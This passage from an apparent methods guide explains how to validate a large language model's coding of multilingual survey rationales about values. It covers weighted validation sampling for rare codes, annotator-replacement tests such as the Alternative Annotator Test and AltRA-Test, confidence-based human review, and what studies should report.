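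The codebook may also need some rewriting for the model. In *Scaling hermeneutics*, Dunivin (2025) adapted nine codes for newspaper passages about W.E.B. Du Bois. GPT-4's average kappa with the human codes was .68 when each code had its own prompt and .60 when one prompt contained the whole codebook. Asking the model for reasons raised average kappa from .59 to .68, a larger gain than Nakamura and colleagues found for step-by-step reasoning. With 30 codes, separate prompts would require 1.5 million requests instead of 50,000, so the developer might use them only for codes with poor agreement in the pilot.

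### Human coders in five languages

The developer next trains at least three coders per language. They practise on the pilot texts and discuss difficult cases, but they code the test texts alone and never see the model's output, since people tend to adopt a model's suggestions. Ideally, none of them helped revise the codebook with the model. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the same two researchers did both jobs, so the model had already influenced how they understood the category.

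With five teams, differences in how the teams code can look like differences between countries. If the German team marks politeness more readily than the Korean team, Germans will seem to want more politeness, and correcting the model's counts to match each team's codes will preserve the error. To detect this, translators could put about 100 texts into all five languages for every team to code. Translation may change the meaning of some texts, but if one team marks politeness twice as often as the others, it is probably using a different standard.

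### Fixing the model's setup

Before anyone sees test results, the developer should finalize the model version, prompt, settings and rules for handling failed output. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that seemingly minor differences in prompts, model settings and even the computing environment can change the codes a model assigns.

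Carmona-Díaz and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero and still saw small differences between runs. They ran it five times and kept any score that came up at least three times. Repeating runs this way makes codes more stable but not necessarily more accurate. In the German study, two runs of GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly, although the model did very badly on the catch-all categories. It failed to assign a valid category to more than 60% of the answers that people had coded as "no reason", which included "don't know" and "???". The developer could use an ordinary program to remove blank and meaningless answers before the model codes the rest.

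The German study's results are also a reason to test a model trained on human codes. Von der Heyde and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines the share of the right texts a coder finds with the share of its marks that are correct, and averaged it over the categories. GPT-4o scored .71 with examples in the prompt and .87 after training on 4,048 human-coded answers. The two human coders had a kappa of .91, and the untrained model's difficulty was partly with the catch-all categories. An older statistical classifier had a median F1 of .83 on the same data, better than any of the untrained models. If the developer can get thousands of human codes, training a model may well be worthwhile, but none of the training texts can be in the test.

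### Drawing a sample with enough rare codes

A code that applies to 2% of texts will appear about ten times in a random sample of 500. If the model finds eight of the ten, its true sensitivity could be from about 44% to 97%. If the sample is split evenly among five languages, each language will have only about two such texts.

Sample-size formulas for overall accuracy can leave too few examples of a rare code. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a linguistic study, recommends a final sample large enough to estimate accuracy to within one percentage point. If the developer expects 95% accuracy, the formula gives about 1,760 texts, but a code that applies to 2% of texts would appear in only about 35 of them.

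Validation is more efficient when people code a larger share of the texts the model flagged than of the rest. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 rationales contain a request for privacy, and the model flags 2,000 texts, including 800 of those 1,000. The developer samples 250 flagged and 250 unflagged texts.

| | All texts | Ask for privacy | Sampled | Ask for privacy in sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
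| Flagged | 2,000 | 800 | 250 | 100 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 48,000 | 200 | 250 | 1 | 192 |

The sample now contains about 101 texts about privacy instead of 10. To estimate how many the whole collection contains, the developer adds up their weights, where a text's weight is the number of texts it represents. This gives 100 × 8 + 1 × 192 = 992, or 2.0% of the collection. Without weights, privacy would seem to appear in 20% of texts.

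Measures of the model's performance also need to be weighted. In the raw sample, the model found 100 of 101 texts about privacy, a sensitivity of 99%. The weighted estimate is 800 of 992, or 81%, close to the true 80%. The model misclassified 30% of the sampled texts but fewer than 3% of the whole collection, because the sample contains so many of its false positives.

If the sample included only flagged texts, the developer would learn that 60% of the flags are wrong but nothing about the 200 privacy texts that were not flagged. The unflagged texts are also the main source of uncertainty. Finding two privacy texts among the 250 unflagged texts instead of one would raise the estimate to 2.4%, and finding none would lower it to 1.6%. The margin of error is about ±0.8 percentage points, compared with ±1.2 for a simple random sample of 500.

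Sampling from a third group can reduce the margin of error. Suppose a keyword list or a second model picks out 3,000 unflagged texts that contain 150 of the 200 missed ones. Sampling 150 flagged texts, 150 of these 3,000 and 200 of the remaining unflagged texts would reduce the margin to about ±0.6 points.

*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) applied a similar design to a much rarer category, mentions of pregnancy in 5,018,079 police reports of car crashes in Texas. A keyword search flagged 6,840 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333 of them. The model also read about a tenth of the unflagged reports to estimate how many the search had missed, and people checked a sample without seeing the model's answers. The corrected estimate was 5,467 crashes, or about one in 900. More than half of random samples of 500 reports would have contained none. However, police usually mention pregnancy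 in plain words, and a keyword search would miss many more requests for autonomy or respect.

With 30 codes, the simplest approach is to give every text its own probability of selection. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) did this to check a model's assessments of 4,879 documents. To reduce the reviewer's reading, it gave each short document a 3.84% chance of selection and each long one 0.715%. Each document's weight is 1 divided by its probability of selection, or about 26 for a short document and 140 for a long one.

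In the five-country project, every text could have a 3% chance of being selected for the validation sample, rising to 15% if the model has flagged it for any of the ten rarest codes. If the model flags about 400 texts per language for each rare code, this yields at most 780 texts per language and 3,900 in total. Each selected text is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, which is about 33 for texts with a 3% chance and 7 for those with a 15% chance.

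Carmona-Díaz and colleagues estimate that a person needs about a minute and a half to code each text. At that rate, three people would need a total of about 290 hours to each code all 3,900 texts, and one person would need 1,250 hours to code the whole collection. Applying thirty codes would probably take longer than applying the ten these researchers used. They also report that GPT-4 saved 87.5% of the time, but they compare its running time with a person's working hours and leave out their own work on the categories, prompts and tests.

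Even this sample is too small for some comparisons. The margin for privacy would be about ±0.4 percentage points for all countries together, but ±0.9 for one country and ±1.2 for the difference between two. The developer could report that about 2% of people want privacy, but not that the share is 2% in one country and 3% in another. More texts would help, particularly in languages where the model does worst. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* describes a way to find such groups by starting with a uniform random sample and then directing more of the human coding to groups with high predicted error.

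### Can the model replace a coder?

For each code, the developer calculates Krippendorff's alpha and its confidence interval, once between the human coders and once between the model and each human coder. Both calculations should use the same texts and weights. Data for rare codes may need to be pooled across languages.

If the model's alpha is slightly lower, it is hard to judge from the two figures alone whether the model is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this that requires at least three human coders and usually 50 to 100 texts. It leaves out one coder at a time and measures whether that coder or the model is closer to the remaining coders on each text. Closeness is the share of the remaining coders who gave the same mark.

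Suppose the test leaves out coder A. On 100 texts, the model is closer to B and C on 8, A is closer on 12, and they tie on 80. A tie counts for both, so the model is at least as close as A on 88% of texts and A is at least as close as the model on 92%. The model wins against A if

model's share > person's share − margin

and the difference is statistically significant. The margin reflects how much cheaper the model is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest .2 for experts, .15 for trained coders and .1 for crowd workers. With a margin of .15, the model has to beat 77% and does so (p = .008). With .1, it has to beat 82%, and 88% is not significantly higher (p = .09).

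The test repeats this for B and C and adjusts for the number of comparisons. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the coders, or two out of three. In the researchers' experiments, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets, but success often varied within a dataset, which is a good reason to run the test for each code. For images of skin lesions, for example, models passed on colour but did poorly on asymmetry.

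The suggested margin depends on the type of coder, but Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that researchers can justify, and the justification can include the consequences of coding errors. A small margin seems wiser for a published comparison between countries.

A model can pass the test even if it misses a rare code entirely. If 2 of 100 texts ask for privacy and all three human coders mark both, a model that never marks privacy is still at least as close to the other two coders as each person is on 98% of texts, so it passes easily. Calderon and colleagues propose a weighting for skewed codes, and a sample with more flagged texts also helps. Ambiguous codes can also make passing easier. With yes-or-no marks and three coders, the model and the person always tie when the other two disagree, and ties shrink the difference between them. The researchers therefore recommend reporting human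 agreement alongside the result and using a smaller margin when agreement is low.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative that does not require the same people to code every text. The test draws many random samples of the texts, with three human codes for each text, and calculates alpha for each sample. It then replaces one of the three codes with the model's and recalculates alpha. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha). If the human alpha is .70, the fall must be less than .03.

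This test uses alpha, so it is harder for a model to pass by ignoring a rare code. In the privacy example, replacing one person with the model that never marks privacy would lower alpha from 1 to about .50. Omar and colleagues still recommend about 100 texts, and more for yes-or-no codes. They also advise against using the test when human alpha is below .2, because even random answers can pass when people barely agree. An alpha of .2 is far too low to trust the codes, even though it is high enough to run the test.

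Researchers tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and 71 of 201 combinations passed the test with the standard prompt. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the coders and used each model's best prompt. Three of the four failed when compared only with Latinx coders. The five-country project should therefore also run the test within each language.

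Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the human coders. If all three coders misread "don't lecture me" as a request for truthfulness, a model that makes the same mistake will pass, and one that reads it correctly will do worse. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model under their test always gives the majority answer, even when it is wrong. To look for shared errors, the developer could add a blind comparison by an outside expert and ask some participants to choose the codes that fit their own answers before they see anyone else's choices.

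### Sending uncertain texts to people

A model can also output a confidence score for each code, so that people need to review only the doubtful ones. This works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that codes scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time. The developer can check this on the human-coded sample, separately for each language, and adjust the threshold for review where the model is overconfident.

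In the privacy example, the model made 1,200 false positives and missed 200 texts. Suppose people review the 5,000 texts with the lowest confidence scores and remove 900 false positives, but all 200 missed texts had high scores and so were not reviewed. The reported share falls from 4% to 2.2%, close to the true 2%, although a fifth of the privacy texts are still missing. If all 200 came from the same country, that country would seem to have nobody who wanted privacy.

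Confidence is therefore useful for saving work, but people also need to check a random sample of the texts the model was confident about. Agreement between repeated runs can't safely replace this check, since GPT-4o made consistent mistakes in the German study. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends setting the triggers for human review in advance, having two people review each case without seeing the model's code, and reporting how often they overturn that code. The final test should cover the combined output of the model and the reviewers.

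### Deciding code by code

These invented results show how the developer might decide.

| Code | Alpha between people | Alpha between model and people | Other findings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | .82 | .80 | Similar in all languages | Automate and correct the counts |
| Kindness | .52 | .50 | Coders often choose politeness instead | Merge with politeness |
| Privacy | .80 | .55 | Many false positives, few misses | Have people check the flagged texts |
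| Autonomy | .76 | .73 | Only .41 in Korean | Automate, but have people code Korean |
| Authenticity | .28 | .31 | People give it different meanings | Drop, or redefine and test again |

The model does slightly better than the human coders on authenticity, but there is no point in automating a code that nobody can apply consistently. Merging kindness and politeness should remove many of the disagreements. The developer still needs to test the merged code on new texts, because it chose the merger after seeing the results on the old ones. It also can no longer tell from the merged code whether people want kindness or politeness.

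Having people code all 10,000 Korean texts for autonomy would be expensive. The developer could instead estimate the share of Korean texts that mention autonomy from the human-coded sample alone and accept a wider margin of error.

The developer should write down the rules for these decisions before the test, because 30 codes in five languages give 150 results, and a few will look good or bad by chance. After making the decisions, the developer corrects the counts using the same weighted sample and one of the statistical methods described earlier.

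### When the model changes

A validation result applies only to the setup the developer tested. In Dunivin's study, GPT-3.5 had an average kappa of .34, half of GPT-4's with the same prompts. Newer models are usually better, but even a better model may over-code a different value or do worse in one language, and the resulting shift in codes would look like a change in public opinion.

The human codes can be reused, so checking a new model takes little work. The new model codes the same 3,900 texts, and the developer compares the results for each code and language. The old weights remain valid because every text had a known chance of selection, although the sample may contain few texts that the new model flags. If the developer revises the prompt to raise the score on these texts, it needs new texts for the final test. It also needs new human codes if the survey question changes or a new country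 joins, because the old sample doesn't represent those answers.

Developers can avoid unannounced changes to the model by running an open model themselves. If they use a commercial model, they should at least save all the output, because nobody can repeat the original coding once the company retires the model.

### What to report

Existing checklists cover much of what readers need. *Depth and Autonomy* (2025) scores studies on how precisely they identify the model, and gives the highest mark only for an exact release, such as "gpt-4-1106-preview". It also records whether they print the full prompt and report agreement both between people and between people and the model. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) adds that researchers should explain how they arrived at the final prompt and release the codebook for people as well as the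 version for the model. For value rationales, a report should include:

- the survey question, the languages and any translation
- both codebooks, with the changes made after the pilot
- the exact model release, full prompt, settings, dates and rate of failed output
- who the human coders were, how they trained, and whether they saw any model output
- how the researchers drew the test sample, with selection probabilities and the number of texts per code and language
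- agreement between people and between the model and people for each code and language, with intervals and the counts of joint yeses, joint noes and splits in each direction
- the decision rules, when the researchers set them, and which codes they merged or dropped
- the original and corrected shares, next to the estimate from human codes alone
- each coder's original codes, if privacy allows
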